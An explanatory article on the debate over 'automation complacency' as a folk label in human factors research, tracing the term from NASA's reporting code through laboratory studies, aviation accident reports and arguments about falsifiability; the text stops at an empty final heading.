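# The criticism of automation complacency as a folk label that assigns blame

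## What is automation complacency, and where did the term come from?

Automation complacency is the supposed tendency of operators, the people who supervise or use an automated system, to check it too little because they assume it is working. The term comes from aviation, where investigators and researchers first applied it to pilots, and is now also used for ship's officers, air traffic controllers and the safety drivers of automated cars. People disagree about whether the term explains anything about operators. The safety researchers Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made the best-known case against it in *Human factors and folk models*. They called complacency a folk model, an everyday notion that people use as if it were a scientific explanation.

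Suppose a pilot is flying at night on an autopilot that has held its altitude without fault on every flight he has made with it. The altitude hold disengages. A small light goes out, no alarm sounds, and the aircraft begins to sink too gently for anyone to feel. The pilot notices four minutes later, when a controller asks about his altitude. One could call him complacent. One could also say that he spent the four minutes entering a new route, that he had last looked at the altimeter a few seconds before the hold disengaged, that the light was outside the part of the panel he was working on, and that several hundred earlier altitude checks had turned up nothing. Both descriptions may be true, but "complacent" describes only the man, while the longer account explains what he looked at and why, and gives a designer something to change, such as the missing alarm. The dispute is over whether the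 word conveys any of that explanation or is only used in place of it.

### The reporting code of 1976

The definition of complacency that later authors most often repeat comes from the coding manual of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA opened the system in April 1976 so that anyone in American aviation could report a hazard confidentially. It received 1,464 reports in the first three months, about 62 percent of them from pilots and other aircrew and 34 percent from air traffic control (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). Staff removed the names, then summarised and classified each report so that an analyst could later find every report in which, for example, fatigue played a part. The coding manual included complacency among its categories for behaviour and defined it as "self-satisfaction", a state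 that "may result in non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

That wording combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a lapse of attention (non-vigilance) and a mistaken belief about the equipment. Because the feeling only "may" lead to the lapse, a pilot could be complacent under this definition and still watch his instruments well. To apply the word "unjustified", analysts had to judge what the pilot was entitled to believe from an account written after the event. The definition also doesn't mention automation, so it would equally fit a crew that assumed without looking that the cabin door was locked.

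Later authors usually credit the wording to page 23 of the 1976 report by Billings and colleagues. But the document they cite, the system's first quarterly report, has only 21 numbered pages and does not contain the word "complacency". Billings and colleagues did list the growth of automation, in the air and on the ground, among the problems that needed study, and they tied the danger to warning functions and to coordination between people. One of their examples came from the Miami air traffic control centre, where radar data processing failed for five minutes on May 16. The safety features also failed, including the indication that should have warned controllers that the display was frozen, and the scopes kept showing an apparently normal picture. A controller could have missed that failure without being self-satisfied or inattentive, because the equipment gave no sign of it.

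Charles Billings and John Lauber had already thought hard about how to classify human error. Both belonged to a group of pilots, flight surgeons, psychologists and engineers that began meeting under NASA's auspices in November 1973. In its working paper, *A Method for the Study of Human Factors in Aircraft Operations* (Barnhart, Billings and colleagues, 1975), the group began with the complaint that a verdict of "pilot error" doesn't explain why the pilot erred. The group asked investigators to build a timeline of the flight and establish what information was available to each person involved, what information they perceived and used, what they then decided, and whether their actions matched their decisions.

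Barnhart and colleagues used the example of a private pilot whose two engines stopped for lack of fuel five miles short of his home airfield in Ohio. They pointed out that his fuel gauges might have read too high as the tanks emptied, or that the wind forecast might have been wrong, and they warned investigators against accepting an outcome as "obvious" evidence of an error. Their scheme included psychological factors such as fatigue, boredom and overload, but not complacency. They also held that such codes can show only how often a factor accompanies an error, not that it caused the error. The same limit applies to the ASRS code, since a thousand reports marked "complacency" would show only that analysts had judged it present a thousand times.

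Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher who studied cockpit automation, openly questioned the term in 1981. (Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment and with each other.) His paper to a Flight Safety Foundation seminar, "Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?", drew on a survey of 100 airline captains. A survey can show how widely pilots blame complacency for accidents, but not whether they are right, since the captains had learned the word from the same accident reports as everyone else. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an aviation consultancy's article on investigators' use of the term, quotes a passage from Wiener's paper that attributes complacency to "the very things that should prevent accidents", among them experience, training and knowledge, and then blames it for hurried checklists, poor monitoring of instruments, shortcuts and bad judgement. If good preparation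 causes complacency and almost any lapse can result from it, investigators can apply the word to almost any accident.

### From a code to a research topic

Automated cockpits gave the word "complacency" a narrower use. A pilot who flies by hand has to read the instruments, because each movement of the controls depends on them. An autopilot removes that need and leaves the pilot to watch for a failure that rarely happens. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983. According to *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024), she argued that designers bring in automatic control because it does the job more reliably or more cheaply than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it works.

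This raised the question of whether people watch a process less well when a machine controls it. Incident reports cannot answer that question because they cover only flights on which something went wrong, and do not count the times operators checked just as rarely and nothing failed. In a laboratory, researchers can make a simulated system fail at chosen times and count the failures that people miss. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment of this type in 1993, and a line of research on "automation-induced complacency" grew from it.

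To run such studies, researchers had to make complacency measurable. Complacency, like trust and workload, is a construct, which researchers infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. One way to measure a construct is to give it an operational definition, which equates it with the procedure for measuring it. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, describes a clear example. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a questionnaire that defines a person's "complacency potential" as their score from rating 20 statements on a five-point scale. One statement is that people save time by using a cash machine rather than a bank teller.

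An operational definition makes studies repeatable, since anyone can hand out the same questionnaire, but the score may not match what people ordinarily mean by complacency. In a later study of 40 undergraduates, which Gawron also describes, the experimenters classed participants as high or low in complacency by whether they scored above or below the group's median. Because this rule only ranks people against one another and doesn't define how little checking is too little, it will class about half of any group as highly complacent, even a group of exceptionally watchful people.

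The word had by now taken on several meanings. The ASRS manual used it for a state of mind, and the questionnaire used it for a lasting disposition. An article in a Flight Safety Foundation magazine (2010) used it for a behavior, defining automation complacency as an operator's failure to keep supervising and monitoring the automation appropriately, and treated the term as interchangeable with "automation overconfidence". An earlier Flight Safety Foundation bulletin (1992) had connected the word with the make-up of a crew, reporting one airline's reasoning that "cockpit complacency" was less likely to develop when a senior pilot in the right-hand seat supervised a younger one at the controls. These uses overlap, but a finding about one does not automatically apply to the others, since the student with a high questionnaire score, the pilot who feels content and the operator who misses a simulated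 failure may be three different people.

### What most definitions share

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, in "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation". They found no agreed definition, but they identified three features that most of the definitions have in common:

- An operator is monitoring an automated system.
- The operator monitors it less often than some standard or optimum requires.
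- The poor monitoring has an observable effect on performance, usually a failure that the operator misses or notices late.

Automation complacency, as a research topic, requires an automated system to monitor, which the everyday word "complacency" does not. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" to be the most common factor, present in 75 percent of them. In a near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back safely from its place of work while trains were running and assumed it could do the same after lunch. The team members agreed that complacency had played a part. They may well have misjudged a risk, but they were not monitoring an automated system, so their case is not evidence about whether people watch reliable machines too little.

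Whether an episode counts as complacency depends mostly on how the operator's monitoring compares with a standard. At Miami in 1976, controllers were monitoring an automated display and the failure was easy to miss, but nothing in the report suggests that they looked at their scopes too seldom. By the features that Parasuraman and Manzey list, the episode would not count as complacency. The pilot with the silent autopilot is a harder case because it depends on how often a pilot should look at the altimeter while entering a new route, which the list does not specify. Somebody has to work that out for each task from the likelihood of a failure, the consequences of missing one, and the operator's other work.

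Requiring an observable effect keeps researchers from diagnosing complacency from a relaxed manner alone, but it also makes the classification depend partly on luck. If two operators neglect the same panel for the same hour, only the one whose system fails will show the effect. Experimenters can avoid this problem by arranging a failure for every participant, but accident investigators work only with cases in which a failure occurred.

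Researchers have not agreed on a definition since then. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) gave the ASRS wording as the definition, and Gawron still opened with it in 2019, although most experiments in between had measured missed failures or questionnaire scores rather than self-satisfaction. Gemma Innes-Jones, a consultant who reviewed the literature in 2012, found that authors had mostly defined complacency in terms of other constructs and that there was little scientific consensus on what it is or how it develops. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which investigators use to sort the causes of accidents, lists complacency among "adverse mental states" but does not define it. *Complacency*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary last modified in December 2024, gives a different definition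 that combines self-satisfaction with one's own performance and an unawareness of danger. The entry begins by cautioning that use of the term is "sometimes disputed".

The lack of a common definition does not by itself discredit the term. Scientists often study something productively for decades before they agree on what to call it, and an experimenter can report a sound result under a poorly chosen term by stating exactly what was measured. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for an accident investigator, who has only one accident to study and no control group. The term's oldest definition also refers to a feeling, which nobody recorded.

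### The course of the dispute

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki opened the present dispute in 2000 with "Attention and Complacency", in which they argued that an operator is complacent only if he checks less often than would be best. Dekker and David Woods criticised the use of labels such as complacency in 2002, and in 2004 Dekker and Hollnagel extended the criticism to folk models in general, including "situation awareness", the field's term for what an operator perceives and understands about the present situation and expects to happen soon. In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as constructs with empirical support. Dekker maintained his position in 2015, writing in *The danger of losing situation awareness* that Moray and Inagaki had shown complacency to be, "in a word, nonsense". The dispute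 revived in late 2024, when Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma argued that human factors was fading as a discipline and cited the 2004 paper against the validity of its constructs. That December, Hollnagel and Dekker criticised the field more broadly for its habit of treating people as unreliable parts of a machine. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accused de Winter and Eisma of cherry-picking their evidence. Salmon (2026), in *As some things fade, others amplify*, accepted some of their points and rejected others.

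## Why do Dekker and Hollnagel say that the word only renames what happened?

Dekker and Hollnagel argued that saying a pilot missed a failure because he was complacent usually gives no reason for the miss, though it sounds like one. They took automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model and made three criticisms of such models. First, people who use them substitute one label for another instead of breaking a broad notion down into things they can measure. Second, no observation can prove a folk model wrong. Third, people easily extend folk models to situations they were never meant to cover.

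Dekker had worked out much of the reasoning two years earlier in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002), a handbook for accident investigators. There he gave the same three marks of what he called folk science. He returned to the subject in *Ten questions about human error* (2005), where one of the questions is why operators become complacent.

A crash investigator has to explain why the crew acted as they did. According to the *Field Guide*, a psychological term such as "complacency" helps with that only if the investigator states which actions in the sequence of events amounted to complacency, whose definition they meet, and how they contributed to the crash. This requires a definition built from things one can observe people doing. The published definitions instead replace "complacency" with another word that is just as broad. So the investigator has only the missed failure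 to go on, and the finding that the crew were complacent repeats, in psychological vocabulary, the finding that they missed it.

Dekker translated several such terms into plain language. He took complacency to mean failing to see how serious a situation was, or failing to follow procedures or good practice. He took loss of situation awareness to mean failing to notice things that were critical in hindsight. Both terms are newer names for the old verdict of "human error", and he warned that they give investigators an illusion of explanation.

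He also considered the investigator who does make the connections. Once a report has set out what the crew did and how it led to the crash, he argued, no label is needed to connect the behaviour to the outcome. On this view the word is either empty or redundant. The same argument would make "pneumonia" redundant, but a doctor who can describe exactly how bacteria inflamed a patient's lungs still uses the word because it helps other doctors recognise similar cases and decide what treatment to try. A redundant label can be worth keeping if the cases it groups share a process. Whether "complacency" groups such cases depends on how people define it.

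### What the definitions leave one to observe

SKYbrary's entry on complacency collects definitions from the literature that critics regard as merely substituting one label for another. The table lists each definition with what an observer would have to find to apply it.

| Complacency equated with | What an observer would have to find |
|---|---|
| Self-satisfaction | A feeling, which the operator might report but need not show in his work |
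| Confidence plus contentment | Two feelings, with the same difficulty |
| Overconfidence | An estimate of the machine, or of one's own skill, that is higher than the record supports |
| A low index of suspicion | Few attempts to check whether a normal-looking reading is false |
| A trait that can reduce awareness of danger | A stable difference between people across many occasions |
| An unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state | A belief, and the evidence the operator had for it at the time |
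| Loss of situation awareness, and unpreparedness to react in time when the system fails | The late reaction itself |

Self-satisfaction is the clearest case of substitution. As SKYbrary's editors point out, looking for self-satisfaction in an air traffic controller's behaviour is no more convincing than looking for complacency. An explanation would need to cover how self-satisfaction arises and how it makes the controller less vigilant, and the definition covers neither. The last definition in the table is worse because it includes the slow reaction that complacency is supposed to explain, so anyone who reacted late was complacent by definition. The engineering psychologist John Flach described a similar circularity in explanations that cite loss of situation awareness.

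The charge is weaker against overconfidence, which can be measured before anything goes wrong. A researcher can ask pilots how likely the autopilot is to disengage without warning in the next hundred hours, and compare their answers with maintenance records. If they answer one in a thousand and the true figure is one in fifty, they are overconfident, whether or not any of them ever misses a failure. This doesn't show that overconfident pilots look at their instruments less. But defining complacency as overconfidence is progress, even though the definition is a single word, because it replaces a vague term with one that can be measured separately.

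"A low index of suspicion" falls somewhere between. Doctors use the phrase for how readily they consider a diagnosis, and one could measure it in a pilot by counting how often he compares the main altimeter with the standby one. Without that count, the phrase is only a metaphor. The definition by unjustified assumption does identify a particular belief, and an experimenter could stop a simulation and ask the pilot whether he thinks the altitude hold is engaged. It is harder to establish that the belief is unjustified. A pilot whose last several hundred checks of the altimeter found nothing wrong had good evidence that the next one wouldn't either, and the definition sets no standard for how much evidence is enough.

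One of Dekker's own examples shows that a replacement term can be informative. He opened his chapter on labels with a press report about the crash that killed John F. Kennedy Jr. According to the report, the American safety board would avoid the words "pilot error" and say instead that Kennedy had become "spatially disoriented". Dekker placed this under the title "Human Error by any Other Name". But spatial disorientation is well understood. The inner ear doesn't register a slow, steady turn, so a pilot without a visible horizon can feel level while the aircraft is banking. Anyone who knows this can predict that the danger is greatest at night and in haze, and that learning to fly by instruments will reduce it. A new term adds nothing only when people know no more about it than about the old one.

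### A definition made of smaller parts

Instead of substitution, Dekker and Hollnagel propose decomposition, which means defining a broad term by smaller parts that one can observe or measure. Dekker's best example in the *Field Guide* is spoilers, the panels that rise from an airliner's wings after landing to help it brake. On many aircraft, the pilots have to arm them with a lever once the landing gear is down and locked. Sometimes they don't, and the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Investigators record a human error because the pilots forgot something and the machinery worked.

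Dekker described the conditions that can lead a crew to forget to arm the spoilers. On an old aircraft, the landing gear can take up to half a minute to lock. By then the crew are already selecting flaps and capturing the glide slope, which come after the spoilers on the checklist. The spoiler handle is on the dark side of the centre console, where the power levers hide it from one of the pilots, and its armed and unarmed positions may be only an inch apart. Many aircraft give no warning that the spoilers are unarmed. A sceptic can check this account with a stopwatch and a ruler, and each part of it suggests something to change.

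SKYbrary's entry on complacency gives a decomposed definition that follows Moray and Inagaki, in which a complacent operator samples a variable less often than is optimal, given what is happening in the system. Sampling means looking at a source of information from time to time. The entry separates sampling from detection, which depends on how clearly the signal stands out and on how much evidence the operator needs before acting (the response criterion).

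The separation matters because looking rarely and failing to recognise what one sees can produce the same average delay. Suppose a pilot looks at an instrument every *T* seconds, a failure begins at a random moment between two looks, and at each look he has the same independent chance *p* of recognising it. On average, the next look comes *T*/2 seconds after the failure, and he then needs (1 − *p*)/*p* further looks. The average delay before he notices is therefore *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*, or *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). This is 30 seconds for a pilot who looks once a minute and always recognises the failure, and also for one who looks every 12 seconds but recognises it only one time in three.

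Both pilots might be called complacent in an accident report. But the pilot who looks every 12 seconds needs a clearer display, while the one who looks once a minute may need an alarm or fewer other tasks. Only the second pilot could be complacent under the decomposed definition, and only if someone shows that once a minute is not often enough.

Decomposition is harder than this example suggests, and Dekker didn't always manage it himself. He listed the processes that investigators should look for behind the labels, such as how people shift attention because of earlier assessments and how they trade one goal against another. An experimenter could measure both. But the list also includes how people "activate and apply knowledge in context", which is about as broad as situation awareness and no easier to break into observable parts.

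In 2004 Hollnagel and Dekker wanted their colleagues to break definitions into parts, which seems to be in some tension with their 2024 complaint that human factors treats people as parts of a machine. They traced that mechanical analogy to Newton and the eighteenth-century French writer Julien Offray de la Mettrie. The two positions are compatible, because breaking up a definition doesn't commit anyone to treating the pilot as a component. But a formula with *T* and *p* in it does describe the pilot much as an engineer would describe a sensor, and someone who rejects that kind of description altogether will have few decomposed definitions to choose from.

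### Boston and Cali

On July 31, 1973, a Delta Air Lines DC-9 approaching Boston's Logan airport in rapidly changing weather struck a seawall about a kilometre short of the runway and slightly to one side. All 89 people on board died. The captain distrusted the aircraft's slightly deficient flight director, a device on the central instrument that shows the pilot where to steer. The American safety board found that the first officer, who was flying, had been so preoccupied with the flight director that he paid too little attention to altitude, heading and airspeed. It added that discrepancies that aren't critical in themselves can rapidly accumulate into a high-risk situation "without positive flight management".

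The 2004 paper cites the report on this accident, and Dekker worked through the case in the *Field Guide*. He argued that investigators today would most likely cite the first officer's automation-induced complacency and the whole crew's loss of situation awareness. Neither term was in use in 1973, and the board didn't need them. The board connected features of the situation with where the first officer's attention went, which could be demonstrated. Dekker thought that replacing this explanation with either label would be the opposite of scientific progress, because the new explanation would be harder to test. He added that neither label specifies much if the same facts fit both equally well.

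This argument about a hypothetical report shows that one could redescribe the Boston crash with the newer labels, but not how often investigators discard better explanations to use them. The 1973 wording also contains folk terms. "Preoccupied" is an everyday word for a state of mind, and "without positive flight management" comes close to saying that the crew didn't manage the flight. The board's account is better because it also states what the first officer attended to and what he neglected, which an investigator can compare with the recorded flight path. The difference between a folk explanation and a scientific one is a matter of degree here.

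The fact that two labels fit the same events is also less damaging than Dekker suggested. A defender could answer that complacency causes the loss of situation awareness, since a crew that checks too little ends up with an outdated picture. With careful definitions, either can occur without the other. A pilot who looks often but misreads the altimeter has lost awareness without being complacent, and one who hardly looks but happens to be right about his altitude is complacent without having lost awareness of it. To use both words properly, an investigator would have to say which facts support each, which Dekker complains that investigators generally don't do.

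Dekker and Hollnagel also cite the Colombian report on an American Airlines Boeing 757 that flew into a mountain near Cali on December 20, 1995. Investigators had the newer vocabulary by then, and the report listed the crew's lack of situational awareness among the probable causes. But it also listed more specific findings, including that the crew did not go back to basic radio navigation when navigating by the flight management computer became confusing. The label did not replace this traceable finding, which is the one another crew could use to learn what to do differently.

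### Folk psychology, models and measurements

The phrase "folk model" recalls a debate in philosophy about folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and feelings. For example, we say that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it would rain. Dekker and Hollnagel cite the philosopher Stephen Stich, who argued in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* that a mature science of the mind might have no use for the concept of belief. One of his reasons was that when we say what somebody believes, we compare their state of mind with our own, so the answer depends on who is judging and for what purpose.

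Someone who calls a pilot complacent knows that the altitude hold had disengaged, and compares the pilot's checking with how they themselves would have checked. Dekker made a similar point in the *Field Guide* when he wrote that saying others lost situation awareness amounts to saying that you now know more about their situation than they did.

Dekker and Hollnagel draw a milder conclusion than Stich. They want their field to put less emphasis on inferred and uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance, which doesn't require anyone to deny that pilots have beliefs. A term's everyday origin isn't a fault in itself, since physicists took "force" and "work" from ordinary speech and gave them exact definitions. Folk psychology also predicts a good deal. If a friend says she intends to take the noon train, one can usually meet her when it arrives. The use of "folk"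 in the 2004 paper is partly rhetorical, and without it the charge is that nobody has defined complacency exactly, as physicists defined force.

Dekker and Hollnagel thought this mattered for research as well as for accident reports, because a model describes what is essential in a performance and so limits what one can measure. The model's parameters specify the measurements. Hollnagel had presented a paper on the subject at a 1998 NATO meeting in Edinburgh, subtitled "You can't have one without the other". If monitoring is modelled as a series of looks, each with some chance of success, the model has the parameters *T* and *p*, and a researcher can record where the pilot's eyes go and test what he recognises when they get there. A model in which self-satisfied operators become less vigilant has no parameters, so the researcher has to measure something else, such as agreement with statements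 about cash machines, and complacency is then defined by that measure.

Requiring a model behind every measure is too strict a rule for science in general. People built useful thermometers long before anyone had a sound theory of heat, because different thermometers agreed fairly well with one another and gave steady readings when water froze or boiled. A measure without a model can be respectable if it shows that kind of regularity, and experiments have to determine whether measures of complacency do.

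### One word for many situations

Overgeneralisation follows from the lack of a definition. Dekker warned investigators that if nothing fixes what counts as complacency, they can interpret the concept as they like and will soon see it everywhere. Aerossurance's survey of the word in accident reports and safety literature supports his warning. Tony Kern, whose book *Flight Discipline* Dekker and Hollnagel cite, found "creeping complacency" in a highly regarded pilot of an EMB-120 turboprop airliner who doubled the rate of climb at the cabin crew's request and nearly caused a fatal accident. American investigators used the word for a police helicopter crew that set out on a demanding night flight and passed up chances to land as conditions worsened. A military inquiry into a soldier's death while parachuting for sport applied it to an organisation's whole approach to safety and training. An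 American offshore regulator's bulletin on complacency in aviation discussed a take-off with the tie-downs still attached and people walking past a tail rotor.

None of these problems came from how someone monitored an automated system. The pilot of the EMB-120 took a risk to oblige a colleague, and the people near the tail rotor may not have thought about it at all. We can learn nothing about either case from an experiment on how students monitor a simulated autopilot. But a reader who knows that psychologists have studied "complacency" for decades may assume that their research supports each of these uses of the word.

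Dekker and Hollnagel seem to have the history backwards. The everyday word "complacency" always had this wide meaning, and researchers adopted it for a narrow purpose. If so, the inquiry into the parachuting death used ordinary English correctly and wasn't extending anyone's theory, and the criticism applies only to people who cite findings about monitoring to support the wider use. Borrowing a common word for a technical purpose also means that readers can't tell which sense a writer has in mind.

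A category can also be too broad to explain anything, even when everyone applies it correctly. An engineer who reported only that a gearbox had suffered a technical failure would still have to find out which part broke and why.

### Opium and glass

People were wary of mistaking a name for an explanation long before the field of human factors existed. In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to cause sleep, and they applaud him. If "complacent" just means "apt to miss failures", then saying an operator missed a failure because he was complacent is the same type of explanation.

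But explanations of this form aren't always worthless. Complacency, understood as a tendency to check too little, is a disposition, like fragility. Something has a disposition because of how it would behave in certain circumstances. If a glass breaks when a waiter puts it down no harder than usual, "because it was fragile" locates the cause in the glass rather than the waiter, and gives people a reason to handle the rest of the set with care. Testing other glasses from the same box could also show that the explanation is false, if they survive.

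Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile is informative because we can have evidence of fragility apart from the breakage, and because a sturdier glass would have survived. An accident investigator often has no separate evidence of complacency. He makes the same mistake as Molière's candidate when he infers complacency from the missed failure and then uses it to explain that failure. A record of how the crew behaved on ordinary days would help. Aerossurance mentions flight data showing that business aviation pilots often skipped the flight control checks before take-off, and an industry association brought up complacency when it reported this. Such data can establish a tendency without relying on any accident, but they don't show whether the pilots were self-satisfied, hurried, or convinced by experience that the check never finds anything.

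As with the sturdier glass, we can ask whether another operator would have done better. Dekker describes a VIP jet that began to oscillate violently in its descent, killing seven passengers who weren't strapped in. The pilots, who could easily be called complacent, had treated a warning light for the pitch system, which controls the aircraft's nose-up and nose-down movement, as a false alarm. The aircraft had been flying with the malfunction for a long time, and the light had been on for months. No checklist covered the problem, and no manual contained the remedy, which was to slow down to less than 260 knots. Any other crew would have had the same light and the same gap in the manuals, so the accident probably wasn't due to anything peculiar to these two pilots. Dekker advised investigators that an explanation isn't finished if it still depends on someone's negligence or complacency.

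Researchers who defend the term would largely agree about that jet. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency results from the interaction of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics. On their account, it is like the brittleness of a plastic that shatters only in the cold, which would be misleading to describe without mentioning the temperature. Used this way, the term can pass the test. A researcher who finds that people look at a gauge less often after an hour of faultless automation has identified a tendency and the conditions that produce it, without relying on a missed failure. "He was working under conditions in which people check less" is then a modest but real explanation of a late response, much like "it was fragile". An accident report fails the test if it offers only the word "complacency", with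 no record of the operator's checking and no comparison with other operators.

### The word as a placeholder

A defender can accept all this and still want to keep the word, because a word can be useful before anyone can explain what it refers to. Geneticists used "gene" for decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of. The "dormitive virtue" that Molière mocked also referred to something real in opium. Chemists isolated morphine from opium early in the nineteenth century, and in the 1970s researchers found the brain receptors to which it binds. Perhaps "complacency" likewise refers to a real cause, not yet identified, that leads people to check a machine less once it has proved reliable.

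This reply works for research if the placeholder limits what could fill it. Geneticists could count the offspring of each type and reject a proposal that gave the wrong ratios. Researchers can run a similar test if complacency stands for a decline in checking as a machine proves reliable. They can vary the machine's reliability, count how often people check it and discard the theories that predict the wrong number. Parasuraman and Manzey claimed no more than this for their model, which they offered as a heuristic framework for further research. But if complacency can stand for self-satisfaction, overconfidence or lost awareness, depending on the occasion, the word doesn't limit the possible explanations, and two laboratories may be looking for different things without knowing it.

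A familiar word also helps specialists talk to outsiders. The review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* suggests that the simplicity of "human error" may have won support for human factors among people outside the field, but warns that it can also have unintended consequences for safety and justice. "Complacency" has a similar advantage, since a manager who has never heard of sampling rates will understand roughly what an adviser is worried about.

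A placeholder term is much harder to defend in an accident report, because nobody may later replace it with an explanation. Innes-Jones proposed that investigators drop the label and ask how the person perceived the risk and how much risk he tolerated. These questions do more than reword the label, because they separate two explanations that "complacency" doesn't distinguish. The person may not have seen the danger, or he may have seen it and judged it acceptable. Better information might help someone who didn't see the danger, but it would do little for someone who had accepted it.

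Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered her approach when it studied near misses among track workers. It judged that a more appropriate perception of risk by the people in charge of site safety, or by signallers, might have prevented five of the ten incidents it examined from 2015 on. The phrase "more appropriate" does not specify what the workers should have perceived at the time. The branch also found that in more than half of the 71 incidents it identified in 2015, circumstances on site had changed from what the planners had envisaged. This finding needs no psychological term, and planners can act on it without first deciding whether anyone was complacent.

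## Can a claim of complacency be shown to be false?

Perhaps the most serious charge in the 2004 paper is that folk models are "immune to falsification". Dekker and Hollnagel considered falsification the most important quality check in science, and they cite the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper held that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this condition because a dry day would contradict it, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" fails because it is true whatever the weather.

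Whether a claim of complacency can be shown to be false depends on what is being claimed. A psychologist may only be proposing complacency as a construct, or may also be claiming that people miss more failures when a machine has been constantly reliable. An accident investigator may be claiming that a particular crew was complacent. Each claim needs different evidence, and critics have often attacked one while defenders argued for another.

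### The reply of 2008

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered in 2008 that nobody can falsify a construct, because a construct doesn't assert anything. Workload, they wrote, "is not a statement of fact", so asking whether it is falsifiable is meaningless. Temperature can't be false either, though a statement about it, such as "this bath is at 40 degrees", can be. In their view, one should ask whether researchers can measure a construct and whether the measurements help predict how well people and machines perform together.

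They argued that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation all meet this standard. They pointed to many experiments that had measured the three constructs through people's behaviour, bodily responses and self-reports, supplemented by computer models. They also argued that the constructs are distinct from performance. A pilot can land perfectly and be exhausted by it, and a designer who knows this can expect trouble when the same pilot has to land in worse weather. A workload score that only counted mistakes couldn't help to predict them.

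The reply's abstract describes the other three constructs as viable but doesn't mention complacency, the critics' main example. Trust is the closest of the three to complacency, since many researchers suspect that operators check a machine too little because they trust it too much. But evidence for trust doesn't automatically support claims about complacency. A safety driver may distrust the car's software and still look at his phone, and a pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may scan his instruments every few seconds out of habit.

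The omission doesn't seem to mean that Parasuraman and Wickens had given up the concept. Parasuraman published his review of complacency with Manzey two years after the 2008 reply, and Wickens still used the term in a set of slides, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, to describe what he had learned from decades of research. But anyone who cites the reply as a defence of complacency has to supply part of the argument.

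### How a construct can fail

The logic of the reply is sound but incomplete. Researchers who adopt a construct usually also assume that its measures all measure the same thing, and that assumption can be false. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked their colleagues to state how each construct relates to others and to check this network of relations against observations at several points. Trafimow, in *Construct Validity*, complains that few researchers understand this demand. Many think it is enough to show that a questionnaire's items group together neatly.

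Workload is an example of a concept that researchers have tested. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, described the usual assumption as a model in which a harder task raises a single hidden quantity, which then affects the operator's ratings, bodily signs such as heart rhythm, and performance on a second task. If the model is right, these measures should change together.

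Different measures of workload often don't agree. In one study, people's ratings of their workload and readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. In four simulation studies, with tasks such as running a nuclear plant or controlling unmanned vehicles, each extra demand raised people's ratings and changed at least one bodily measure, but the pattern of these changes differed from task to task. Heart rate variability, which is supposed to fall under high workload, sometimes rose. Matthews and colleagues also compared ratings with performance on a range of demanding tasks, and people who reported a higher workload performed reliably worse in only four of ten comparisons.

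These results are a problem for both sides. The belief that workload is one thing has failed several tests, which suggests that it is meaningful to ask whether a construct is falsifiable. But the critics had called workload a folk model too, and a notion that has failed tests can't be immune to falsification. Whatever immunity workload has comes from researchers who keep using it in the same way after seeing the results.

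Researchers can test complacency the same way, by comparing questionnaire scores with how often people check a machine or follow its bad advice. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) reports an experiment in which ninety people solved traffic-route problems with recommendations from an AI system, which gave its reasons to only some of them. Those who saw the reasons scored lower on one dimension of complacency, the potential to alleviate workload, but behaved more complacently. One experiment doesn't settle much. If others kept finding the same mismatch, they wouldn't show that complacency is "false", but they would be good reason to stop using one word for both the questionnaire scores and the behaviour.

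### A hypothesis about reliable machines

The charge that claims of complacency cannot be shown to be false is weakest against general hypotheses. One such hypothesis is that people detect fewer failures when a machine's reliability has been constant than when it has varied. To test this, an experimenter can give two groups the same simulated system, keep its reliability constant for one group and vary it for the other, and count how many failures each group catches. If a large experiment finds no difference, the hypothesis is wrong for that task. Experimenters have found no difference when people had only one task to do.

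A defender can respond that complacency requires a competing task. Popper distrusted such changes to a theory when they only protected it, but accepted them when they allowed new tests. This change can be tested, because an experimenter can add a second task and see whether the effect returns. A defender who answered every null result by saying that the participants hadn't yet become complacent, without specifying how long that should take, would only be protecting the theory.

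The critics can point out that this hypothesis doesn't need the word "complacency". A longer version is that constant reliability makes people complacent, and complacency makes them miss failures. If researchers infer complacency from the missed failures, the claim that complacency caused them can't be false. To make it testable, researchers need a separate measure, such as how often people look at a gauge before anything has gone wrong. If the group with the constantly reliable machine looked at the gauge as often as the other group but caught half as many failures, too little checking couldn't be the reason.

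A theory that predicts only that detection will fall is also fairly easy to confirm. If two groups differ at all, a coin toss would predict the direction of the difference correctly half the time. Meehl made this complaint about much of psychology. A theory that predicted a fall from 80 to 50 percent would be much more likely to be wrong, and would deserve more credit if the experiment showed that fall.

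### A verdict on one crew

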